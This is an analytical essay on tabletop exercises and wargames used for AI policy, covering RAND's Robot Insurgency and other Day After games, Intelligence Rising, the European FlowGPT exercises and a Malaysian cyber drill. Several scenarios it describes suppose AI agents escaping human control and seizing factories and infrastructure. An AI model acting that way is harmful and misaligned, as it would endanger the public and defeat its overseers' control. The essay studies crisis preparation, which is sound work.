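# Tabletop exercises and wargames as tests of AI governance and of engagement with states of concern

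## What are tabletop exercises and wargames, and why are they used on AI policy?

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which people take assigned roles, often those of ministers or senior officials, and work through an invented crisis together. In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, and there are usually opposing sides. Armed forces have long used both to train officers and to think through campaigns. Civilians have used them in other fields, and the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) mentions natural disasters and economic cooperation among the subjects. Since 2017, researchers have added artificial intelligence (AI) to these subjects.

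In an AI exercise, participants may play a government's crisis committee, or competing governments and companies. Some scenarios let them work with a government that their own treats as hostile, so the exercises interest diplomats as well as emergency planners. An official can spend an afternoon trying a policy that she could not easily propose at work. It is unclear whether this produces anything useful, and the answer depends largely on the kind of exercise.

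### The parts of an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times from the spring of 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. They learn that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that the government does not know who launched it. They discuss what to recommend. In a second briefing, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They then have to advise the President again.

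Each of those two rounds of information and decision is a turn. The news about the AI agents is an inject, meaning new information or an event that the organisers introduce during play. Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' moves. Robot Insurgency needs very little of it, because RAND wrote the scenario in advance and the second briefing comes regardless of what the committee recommended in the first round.

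Adjudication matters far more in Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues helped to create, have run for years, and discuss in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In its original tabletop form, four teams play two states and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, in its own words, and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. If one team tries to steal another's AI model, the facilitator decides whether the theft succeeds, with the help of scores for each team's "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. The people who adjudicate a game are called the white cell. One facilitator can be enough for a short game, but a wargame lasting several days may need a large white cell and sometimes a year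 or more of planning.

Writers use these terms loosely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although its competing teams and resolved moves make it a wargame by the definitions above. The distinction still matters for interpreting results, because a rash recommendation in the first turn of Robot Insurgency has no consequences for the players in the second, whereas in Intelligence Rising it does, based on one facilitator's judgement of what would have happened.

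### From Kriegsspiel to AI

The modern wargame descends from the Prussian Kriegsspiel ("war game"), for which the army officer Georg von Reisswitz published rules in 1824. Two sides gave orders for troops on a map. An umpire, who did the job a white cell does now, carried out the orders and settled the fighting with dice and tables.

Wargames at RAND began to include diplomacy in the mid-1950s. Its staff wanted to study the political side of the nuclear standoff, which had hardly any history to learn from, and two of its divisions built rival versions of what they called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an archival study in the *Texas National Security Review*, compares the two. The mathematicians tried to express political behaviour in quantities that game theory could handle, while the social scientists wanted realism and left room for history, culture and psychology.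 Players of the mathematical version used nuclear weapons several times. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied them both. Players of the social scientists' version never used a nuclear weapon, and at least one participant thought that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

One institution gamed the same subject with two designs in the same few years and got opposite results. The mathematicians' version failed, while the social scientists' version spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. According to the article, realism explains the difference because it made the players feel the weight of their decisions. That may be right, but the two games differed in so many ways that the comparison cannot single out realism as the cause.

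The first AI games were similarly loose. In July 2017 researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy, and in 2019 a wider group turned it into Intelligence Rising, with fixed teams and rules. RAND later adapted its older crisis format, the Day After exercise, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Governments have also taken part directly. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is the report on that exercise.

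RAND's Rich Girven says that by about October 2025 his team had run 52 exercises using nine AGI scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that is roughly 13 players each. An undated RAND page, *RAND's "Day After" AGI Games*, gives the total only as "hundreds". *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report in the same series, covers ten runs of a single scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

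These totals are a poor guide to how often serving officials have rehearsed an AI crisis. RAND's table of players for Robot Insurgency adds up to 50 people. Of these, 17 were current or former members of the US government, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The published breakdown of groups for Intelligence Rising covers AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student societies, but has no category for government departments.

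### Why AI invites the method

Smith and colleagues give the fullest argument for using games to prepare for AI policy decisions. AGI does not exist, and experts disagree about how to define it. Its effects on security could be very large, but nobody can say what form they will take. They argue that the US government is therefore unlikely to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, and that policy will more probably evolve through crises and incidents that force a response. A government can still prepare for those crises. A game helps by putting people through a simulated crisis and recording which questions they cannot answer, which capabilities they try to use and find missing, and which plans they wish somebody had written.

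The weakest part of this argument is the prediction that policy will come through crises. Smith and colleagues support it with a paper by Joel Predd, one of their co-authors, so it is an informed judgement by the people who run the exercises rather than a finding. The judgement is still plausible, and the case for gaming does not need it to be entirely right, because a government that legislates early will still face incidents that its laws did not foresee.

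Speed is another reason to use these exercises. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, argue that technology is advancing faster than policy and regulation, and that private firms do most of the frontier research, so governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. RAND designed its format around this problem, setting its crises only 12 to 18 months ahead and telling players to assume that politics and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today. A session takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with people from many professions. Smith and colleagues consider this range an advantage because no single profession can claim to know which of AGI's possible effects will matter.

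Games are also used because some AI scenarios have no precedent. Flood planners can study past floods, but there are no past cases of AI agents seizing factories, so the next best thing is a record of how informed people reason when they have to suppose that it has happened. The lack of precedent also leaves organisers with little to check the scenario against. Experts could quickly spot an unrealistic flood in an exercise, but an AI scenario can be badly wrong for years before anyone can know.

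The designers' views also matter more under these conditions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that Intelligence Rising has two purposes, to explore possible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Designing a game to raise awareness of those risks means assuming they are real, which is part of what the game is supposed to explore.

### What a game can explore and what it can test

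Elizabeth Bartels, who designs and studies policy games, distinguished four kinds of game in a 2020 work that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The questions in the right-hand column are examples.

| Kind of game | What it does | A question it could take up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System exploration | Draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop | If AI agents escaped control, which institutions would have to act first? |
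| Alternative conditions | Compares what players decide under different circumstances | Do leaders hold back from retaliating for longer when a hotline exists? |
| Innovation | Looks for options that break with current policy | What could two rival governments offer each other in a shared emergency? |
| Evaluation | Judges players' actions against a standard | Does a ministry's incident plan reach the right people in time? |

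System exploration and innovation games can reveal considerations or options that nobody had thought of, but they cannot show that an option is good. Only an evaluation game tests a decision, and the test is only as good as the standard used to judge the result. Testing is straightforward for an incident plan with deadlines. It is much harder for a choice such as sharing safety research with a hostile government, because people who disagree about the choice will mostly disagree about the standard as well.

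An alternative conditions game tests how a circumstance affects what people choose. To learn whether a hotline delays retaliation, organisers would have to run the same crisis with and without one, change nothing else, and repeat it with comparable players enough times to average out chance differences. Few AI exercises come close to this. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which was sensible for exploring a problem but made the runs harder to compare. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will require further analysis, over a sufficiently large number of runs of one scenario. Their exercises are currently system exploration, with a little innovation in sessions where players also ask what earlier action might have averted the crisis.

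Intelligence Rising doesn't fit neatly into any of Bartels's four types, because its main aim is to teach and all four types exist to collect information for policy. It does fit a simpler division into teaching, exploration and analysis, published by Lawfare, an American website on law and national security.

Specialists in gaming tend to be modest about what games can prove. In RAND's *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, Schwabe (1994) wrote that gaming "is not a solution method" and that a good game's output is increased understanding. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published by War on the Rocks, Bartels advises officials who commission games to expect topics for further analysis from broad questions and more specific hypotheses from focused ones. Either result then has to be checked by another method.

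### "States of concern"

The phrase "states of concern" comes from American diplomacy. On 19 June 2000, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in a radio interview that her government was now using it for the countries it had been calling "rogue states". According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, she explained that these countries worried Washington because they backed terrorism, were building missiles and had a "desire to disrupt the international system". Two days later her spokesman, Richard Boucher, told reporters that the new term was more a description than a change in policy. He declined to say how many such states there were. American Foreign Relations' *Post cold War Policy Rogue states and states of concern* reproduces the exchange.

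Commentators at the time did not agree on the number either. The Japan Times' *Suddenly no more rogues* (2000) counted seven rogue states: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, left out Sudan and Syria, and Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, left out Cuba as well. O'Sullivan thought that by switching to "states of concern", the US government admitted it needed to rethink its policy towards these countries but did not supply a new strategy. The 2002 US National Security Strategy went back to "rogue states". A state of concern is therefore a state that some other government regards as dangerous or untrustworthy, and has never been a fixed legal category.

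China was on none of the three lists. Whether the phrase fits it now is open to dispute, and there is no official definition to settle the question. People who regard China as bent on disrupting the international order can point out that Albright's description included exactly that. But the label came into use for smaller, largely isolated countries that Washington was trying to contain, whereas China is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and has full diplomatic relations and an enormous trade with the United States. Using the phrase for China in an exercise also prejudges how far players should trust its government, which may be one of the questions they are there to consider. "Rival" better covers the two roles that players discussed for China in Robot Insurgency, as a possible attacker and, if AI agents turned out to be responsible, as a partner whose help they would need quickly.

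Nearly all the published AI games cast China as the counterpart. China has leading AI companies, which give it something to race with, trade and withhold. Iran and North Korea, the countries for which officials coined the phrase "states of concern", have nothing comparable, so a lesson about dealing with Beijing over AI may not apply to them.

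## How is an exercise on an AI crisis built and run?

Robot Insurgency is a convenient example because Smith and colleagues published enough about it for an outsider to follow the work from the first question to the final report. RAND adapted it from a method its staff devised in the early 1990s for nuclear crises, and some odd-looking features of the AI version make sense when compared with the original.

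The US Air Force was then paying RAND to study what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes four series of exercises, each with its own scenario, in which 239 people took part. Most were officials, military officers, congressional staff, consultants or think-tank analysts, and five worked in the media. Teams of 6 to 12 acted as the President's advisers and wrote the President a memo at each of three steps. On "The Day Of", they faced a crisis that was about to change the nuclear balance. On "The Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. For "The Day Before", the organisers moved the clock back by months or years and asked which policies, adopted then, would make such a crisis less likely or less damaging.

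The researchers had considered four other methods. A literature review would have covered only people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A questionnaire would have produced percentages that looked more exact than they were, because the team could not draw a random sample. They rejected a wargame, with one team playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, because each game might develop differently, making the teams' choices hard to compare, and because running it would distract them from watching the players. The Day After method is therefore closer to an opinion survey than to a wargame. Organisers give many groups the same invented problem and collect the positions that people take. Millot and colleagues claimed no statistical weight for their findings. They believed that they had found the main schools of thought in the coming Washington debate, but whether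 they had depended on their choice of players.

### The question and the players

Robot Insurgency examines how the US government should prepare for large cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state or nobody controls them. It emphasises loss of control, conceding that it is unclear how this would come about but arguing that the possible damage is large enough to justify the attention. Like the rest of the series, it looks for answers in the questions, missing capabilities and missing plans (which RAND calls playbooks) that came up during play.

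RAND started the project itself, without a request from any government department, and paid for it from its own income and from gifts. The donors included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Most advice on game design assumes a sponsor with a problem to solve. In October 2017, 17 wargamers, most of them from the US armed forces, defence contractors and research centres, met to work out what makes a game valid and useful. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) advises designers to agree on a specific question with the sponsor, base the design on it, and keep the sponsor involved through to the final report. But it says the sponsor should not play the home side ("Blue") or adjudicate, because a person with a stake in a plan may not want to find its flaws. This advice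 is based on professional experience, not on measurements of which games worked. Because RAND had no government sponsor, it avoided pressure from one, but it also had no official waiting to use the results in a decision.

To find players, the team listed current and former officials whose most recent office had dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's AI specialists. It sent invitations to the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and to the intelligence agencies. Analysts came from RAND, universities and other think tanks. The team mixed people who knew AI well with people who did not, since a real committee would contain both. It wanted at least ten players per run, and scheduled runs only for dates when it was confident of getting them.

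The four runs drew these players:

| Run | Senior officials ("principals"), current or former | Government staff, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Everyone in run 4 had government experience, while run 3 consisted mainly of junior analysts and had one person from government. Smith and colleagues write that two groups had principals playing roles they knew first-hand and that the other two mixed former principals with analysts, but their table shows no principals in run 3.

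The mix of participants matters because Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a point but not which ones. Agreement among all four groups is more impressive because the groups differed. If only two raised a point, a reader cannot tell whether they were the two with the most officials or the two with the fewest.

### The scenario and the two turns

H. A. DeWeerd, who wrote scenarios at RAND, complained in 1974 that designers usually begin with the crisis they want and then add background until it looks plausible. He preferred to build the background from current trends and see which crises followed. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a blog post on gaming methods, replies that designers seldom have the choice, because a sponsor normally picks the problem before any designer is involved. RAND's designers did have the choice with Robot Insurgency, but they still started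 with the crisis. They wanted to cover both AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, so they wrote a cyberattack that turns out to be a loss of control.

Practical considerations can even decide which hostile country appears in an exercise. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 project that used the Day After method to study attacks on computer networks. The designers drafted four scenarios, and the two strongest candidates were an Iranian bid to dominate the Persian Gulf and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. They chose Iran because senior players would find a Gulf crisis more familiar, the team could adapt an exercise it had already tested, and the danger of nuclear war with China would have affected every decision. The designers also admitted that they had packed the most serious cyber threats they knew of into one short period. They tried the exercise on RAND staff in two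 cities before letting outsiders play, and kept changing it through seven sessions.

In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, players received invented intelligence reports and public information about the attack, including reports of similar attacks abroad. An expert briefed them and answered questions. The facilitator, in the role of National Security Advisor, then led a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an earlier RAND report in the series, used the same device. The committee could also discuss courses of action from its imaginary staff, such as military action against a suspected state or shutting down digital systems to stop the attack from spreading.

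Turn 2 was set one week later and opened with a second expert briefing, which blamed the uncontrolled AI agents. Players reviewed their recommendations and advised the President again. Any group that had leaned towards retaliating against a state learned that it would have hit the wrong target. The twist is effective, but it can surprise a player only once. Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped to develop crisis games, compared this kind of problem to a face hidden in a drawing. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, and anyone who has seen it can hardly stop seeing it. RAND has now published the twist, so later runs of Robot Insurgency need either players who have not read about it or a different culprit.

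In two hours, each of the 11 to 14 players had at most about ten minutes to speak, and less after two briefings and the facilitator's questions. CIGI's full-day exercise in Canada, which split people into breakout groups, left far more time for argument, but senior officials are less likely to give up a whole day, and an exercise that long is unlikely to be repeated dozens of times.

### Looking back from the crisis

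The original method differs from an ordinary crisis exercise in its last step, "The Day Before". *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* compares this step with the pre-mortem, a technique of the psychologist Gary Klein. People who have drafted a plan imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed disastrously, and each of them writes down what went wrong. Because everyone is asked to criticise the plan, nobody has to be disloyal to do so. A Day After group does something similar without needing a plan to criticise, and its members have just spent an hour or more playing through the failure.

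The step also changes what people discuss. In a crisis, most options are no longer available, and players argue over the few that remain. Although the scenarios in the nuclear exercises centred on the use of a weapon, many participants concluded that policy should concentrate on preventing such situations.

Smith and colleagues call this step backcasting. Futures researchers normally use that word for starting from a desired future and working out how people might get there, as RAND (2025) describes in the proceedings of a workshop it ran with the Long Run Institute in June 2024. A group that works back from a disaster will tend to list safeguards and warning systems, while one that works back from a good outcome, such as two rival governments having contained a dangerous AI system together, has to think about what each government did to bring it about. An exercise on engagement may need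 to work back from both kinds of outcome.

At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asked players to reassess their initial responses and strategies. In some runs, but not all, they also went back to a time before the attack. At least two of the four groups did this backcasting, because two used it to discuss whether manufacturers should build shutdown switches into robots and other networked machines. Smith and colleagues do not explain why the step was left out of other runs. The most likely reason is time, since the original method had three steps and RAND now has to fit its exercise into two hours.

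Players who skip the look back answer only as crisis managers, so analysts have to derive any advice about preparing from what the players lacked. Players who do look back can also object to a remedy. In the two groups that worked back to shutdown switches, people raised concerns about security and civil rights that a committee in the middle of an emergency could easily have ignored.

### From the notes to the after-action report

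A notetaker recorded each discussion, including needs that players implied but did not state. RAND analysts who had watched the discussions then searched the notes for the judgements that the players' recommendations depended on. Their after-action report lists seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

Some items on those lists came from the players, and others are the analysts' inferences. For example, players asked which machines they could shut down without shutting down everything. From that, the analysts inferred a need to know what systems are in use across the country, to work with the companies that run them and possibly to install manual backups. Smith and colleagues usually make clear when they are inferring, but analysts working from notes have a good deal of freedom to decide which remarks mattered. The 1993 teams had to write a memo at each step, so the researchers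 had the groups' conclusions in writing. Smith and colleagues mention no such document for Robot Insurgency.

Players can also check the record. *The Executive Team*, a set of course notes on discussion-based wargames, recommends a short "quick look" report that paraphrases what people said so that they can confirm it. The report should not commit the organisers to any contentious result, because something that seems certain during the final session may look flawed on review. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues describe no check by the players, although two RAND colleagues reviewed the report. Downes-Martin and colleagues would have an independent board review the objectives, scenario and design as well as the analysis. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can correct an overstatement, but cannot fix a leading question in the briefing because the exercise has already been run.

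### Design choices and their costs

RAND combined open discussion with ready-made options. Open discussion lets players raise ideas the organisers had not thought of, which is the main reason for inviting people from many professions. But the results are hard to compare because groups may work on different problems. A fixed menu makes comparison easy because the organisers can count how many groups chose each option. Peter deLeon warned in a 1973 RAND paper on scenario design that a menu may discourage players from inventing anything new, and that its writer may unconsciously make some options more attractive than others. This is a particular danger when testing engagement. If the staff paper offers three kinds of retaliation and one vague line about talking to the other government, the organisers learn little about a group's views on talking when it chooses to retaliate. RAND also changed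 the courses of action between runs of Robot Insurgency, which makes it hard to say how far the options steered the players.

An exercise with a single team is cheap and easy to run, and every group faces the same events, but it has no opposing side. Schelling thought that a game needed at least two groups making decisions separately, neither knowing everything that the other knows or intends. That separation produces bluffs, misread signals and bargains, which a single team cannot produce on its own. In Robot Insurgency nobody played China, the companies that had built the AI or the agents themselves. When players said they would need China's help against the agents, nobody was there to refuse, ask for something in return or suspect a trick. Opposing teams would supply those reactions, but the games would diverge from one another, as Millot and colleagues feared, and the organisers would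 need people who could play the other government convincingly.

Once players' moves can change events, somebody has to decide how. Expert judgement can deal with almost anything the players try. At RAND, William Jones described games in which teams wrote orders for a whole period, and a control team then worked out the consequences, chose how far to move the clock and wrote the next situation. But the outcome depends on what the experts already believe, and other experts might have decided differently. Organisers can instead use rules, which people can inspect and which can be applied in the same way every time. In a RAND game on recycling, players from industry and government made choices about investment and regulation, and a model calculated the prices, profits and losses they would face in the next round. Designers can write such rules for packaging because they know roughly how its market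 works, but they would be guessing about an AI race, and a precise rule could make the guess look like knowledge. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend a written set of rules approved by the sponsor, which at least allows people to argue about the assumptions before play starts.

RAND asked for only light role-play. Players represented the interests of their assigned office but did not have to follow them strictly or imitate anyone who had held the post. Light role-play lets players start at once and draw on what they know, including the 33 analysts, who might have had little idea how a treasury secretary behaves. But it also makes it unclear whether a player's recommendation comes from the person or the office. Strict role-play would bring out more of the conflict between departments that shapes real decisions, if the players know the departments well. Downes-Martin and colleagues say that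 players should reliably represent the tastes and beliefs of the people whose roles they take, and that ideally the decision makers should play themselves. Run 4 came closest to this, but it was probably also the hardest run to fill, and RAND could not have repeated it many times with fresh people.

Organisers also have to choose how far ahead to set the crisis. Jones defended scenarios that start from current events and add only near-future equipment, because many international disputes last for years. RAND likewise uses a near-term, largely unchanged world. Players can then use the institutions, laws and alliances they know, and do not have to learn an imaginary world in two hours. This works less well when the new equipment is an AI agent that can spread across the world's networks and run factories, because weaker AI systems would probably have come first and already changed companies,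 armed forces and politics.

The date of a near-future scenario also passes quickly. Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 and early 2026, less than 12 months after its first run in spring 2025, although the stated gap is 12 to 18 months. When Smith and colleagues published the report on 22 October 2025, the imagined crisis was almost due. A scenario set ten years ahead would leave room for new institutions, including joint ones with a rival, but players would be guessing about nearly everything, and officials could more easily dismiss the results.

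### What a test of a decision would need

Smith and colleagues asked how the government should prepare, which is a good question for exploration, but a test needs a decision that somebody could take or refuse. For example, players in all four runs of their exercise wanted a way to find out quickly who was behind an AI-enabled cyberattack, so a test might have players decide whether the government should fund a unit that can do this within, say, two days.

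The organisers would then have to write down, before anyone plays, what would count for and against the unit. They might check whether a committee avoids recommending force against a state that turns out to be innocent, and count how many of its turn 1 measures still make sense in turn 2. Downes-Martin and colleagues give a reason to settle this early. They list three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud, and say that all three are present in wargaming. Researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be exactly repeatable. These conditions don't prove dishonesty, but even honest organisers who choose their criteria after the game will be tempted by the ones that favour the answer they expected.

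RAND has come closest to doing the comparison. Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see how much this helps. They also suggest giving players finished playbooks to criticise. The groups in the four existing runs were too different for those runs to make a good baseline, so the organisers would have to run the old version again alongside the new one.

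The new capability must also be able to fail. Downes-Martin and colleagues insist that Blue must be able to lose, and a unit that always named the right culprit on time would make any committee look wiser than it is. In some runs the unit should report late or accuse the wrong state, as a real one sometimes would.

Players in every run also wanted a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency, but a committee of Americans can only show whether Americans would use one. A decision about engagement depends on whether the channel would help. To test that, the organisers would need a second team, playing the Chinese government, that could ignore the call, lie or ask for something in return. They could keep the runs comparable by limiting that team to a few prepared replies, but the test would then depend on how well they had guessed what Beijing would say.

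## What have officials found when they rehearse AI crises at home and with allies?

The best evidence of how officials handle a simulated AI crisis comes from three exercises in which senior government policymakers played every role. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed them for Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played the Cabinet, using RAND's Day After method. The scenario drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila.

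### FlowGPT and its open-weight competitor

In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the company that developed it, so the Cabinet has some influence and can press the company to restrict access or add safeguards. In the second turn, a competing model appears that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Once criminals have copies, nobody can revoke their access, and any plan that relied on the developer's cooperation stops working.

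In all three countries, the officials argued over whether they faced a national crisis. Countries suffer cyberattacks every day, and most never reach a cabinet. AI misuse of this kind makes familiar attacks faster and more numerous, so there may be no single event that marks the start of an emergency. Shamir and colleagues report that the debate took time the players could have spent responding, and that the players wanted governments to agree in advance on the triggers that turn an AI incident into a national crisis.

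The players also found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks. Without one, such a trigger would be hard to write. The Cabinet could not decide what to protect first and would struggle to tell how much worse than normal the situation had become.

The Cabinet also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT independently, so it relied on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of the risks. Players wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate models, and a requirement that developers regularly share information with the government through set channels. They thought the government could use public funding and contracts as leverage to obtain that information.

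In the scenario, the state had funded the company, so acting against it meant admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset. A government that invests in a developer to influence it may later hesitate to use that influence. Funding also gives a government no influence over a foreign company that does not want its money, or over people who already have an open-weight model.

Players' proposals for protecting infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems to find their weaknesses. They had a clearer view on what to tell the public, and thought specific, practical information for the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence.

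Although the attackers in the scenario were criminals, the officials also had to consider how far to cooperate with governments they did not trust. They discussed whether to keep threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods, within a small group of trusted governments or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. Criminals with a powerful model would probably attack people in rival states too, and those governments might know something about the same gangs. But a government warned about a weak point would also learn where to attack, and might learn how the sender found it. Shamir and colleagues present the choice as an open question. As in Robot Insurgency, nobody in the room represented a government the officials did not trust.

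The scenario's design produced some of these results. The designers chose a developer that the state had funded, and players who lacked an independent evaluation of the model were bound to want one. The argument about the threshold is more informative, because the officials could have agreed quickly that this was a crisis but did not.

### RAND's overlapping sets of games

RAND has run many more Day After games under its own name. Four of its reports group them as follows.

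| Set | Games | Period | Scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games played in Europe or set there |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese influence campaign and attacks on AI infrastructure |
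| Economic disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |

These add up to 76 games, but that total probably counts some of them twice. The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both sets of 26. RAND ran the games in the European set during the same months as those in the loss-of-control set, which also has a European scenario.

The subjects also partly reflect who paid. RAND lists Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving among the donors behind the loss-of-control report, and all three support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND funded the societal warfare and economic games itself. None of this shows that donors influenced the findings, but the funding may help explain why loss of control gets so much attention.

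Gregory Smith, first author of the Robot Insurgency report, also co-wrote the reports on societal warfare and economic disruption, with different colleagues each time. In the societal warfare games, players again acted as the Principals Committee. They faced a Chinese campaign that exploited Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

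Officials had trouble working out what was happening. Protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and physical attack overlapped, and they struggled to decide in time who was responsible and what to do. They doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses could counter such a fast campaign. They also thought state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack.

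Smith and colleagues also report that players "found" that the hostile messages did not have to be convincing to work, because the people they reached already distrusted the government and AI companies. This may be true, but seven groups discussing a fictional campaign cannot establish it. Nobody sent the messages to a real audience, and the scenario already assumed that the campaign had caused unrest. The claim is better treated as a hypothesis, which researchers could check with surveys and studies of past influence campaigns.

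If people distrust AI companies because they have lost work or fear accidents, a better government response to foreign propaganda will not remove the cause. Smith and colleagues recommend retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from companies, as well as faster attribution.

The players in the economic games came from Asia, Europe and the United States. Some worked at think tanks or specialised in AI policy, and others had served in government or led companies or civil society groups. Most of the 26 games had 10 to 16 players, or very roughly 260 to 420 places in total, though some people may have played more than once. Smith and colleagues used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. This is practical for so many discussions, but a summary of common themes can easily omit an objection that only one group raised.

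In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes, unemployment systems or job programmes could respond. They also worried that if output grew while employment fell, the government would collect less income tax just as more people needed its help. Players repeatedly warned that a few companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. These concerns are sensible, but the games started with an economic crisis caused by AGI, which likely prompted players to warn of one. Their views on which existing policies would fail first are more useful.

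Smith and colleagues recommend monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising in advance emergency spending that would start when job losses pass a set level. They also suggest testing ideas such as a shorter working week or a universal basic income before a crisis leaves no time to discuss them.

Competition with China left the players with a dilemma, because adopting AI faster to keep up might worsen instability in the United States, while slowing down might lose the country economic and geopolitical ground. Smith and colleagues recommend international coordination on taxation and trade. An understanding with China about the pace of adoption would address the dilemma more directly, but only if each government believed the other was keeping to it.

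### Agencies working side by side

Outside RAND's series, the fullest account of a national exercise comes from Malaysia, where the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia ran one on 22 September 2025 with support from the US embassy. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* describes how policymakers, security agencies, regulators and business representatives dealt with a simulated four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation during a politically sensitive period. The campaign escalated over three phases, and in each one participants advised ministers and national agencies.

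Most participants responded only within their own agency's jurisdiction, although facilitators had told them at the start that they were welcome to coordinate. One group did consider how it could support other agencies. ISIS Malaysia suggests that participants may have been keeping to their assigned roles, or that the agencies may have no relationships, partnerships or protocols to draw on. The lack of coordination would be a product of the exercise if the first explanation is right, but a serious weakness in Malaysia's defences if the second is. The organisers lean towards the second and recommend exercises to build trust between agencies. They could have checked by asking participants afterwards whether such protocols existed and whether they knew whom to call in the other agencies.

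The organisers also criticise the participants for being reactive. Several groups opened investigations into the source of the attacks in the first phase, but players were unsure what should happen once these finished. Some asked whether the results should go to the Attorney General's Chambers before the government blamed anyone. The exercise's design partly explains why the investigations came to nothing. By ISIS Malaysia's own account, groups dropped them in the second phase because the next situation report did not mention them. Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman of the Malaysian armed forces had warned in his opening remarks against scenarios that were too scripted, but lack of time seems to have made this one so. Players became immersed only in the latter half of the second phase, and the organisers recommend a full day next time.

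ISIS Malaysia also noticed "glaring blind spots" about geopolitics. Participants may have been inexperienced, but a foreign embassy supported the event, so they may also have been reluctant to discuss which other foreign government was responsible.

It also observes that AI-enabled attacks can spread within hours, while coordination between agencies typically takes days or weeks. The exercise compressed four weeks of events into less than a day, so the organisers could not have measured this delay during play. The observation is a judgement about how the agencies normally work, which the people who work in them are well placed to make.

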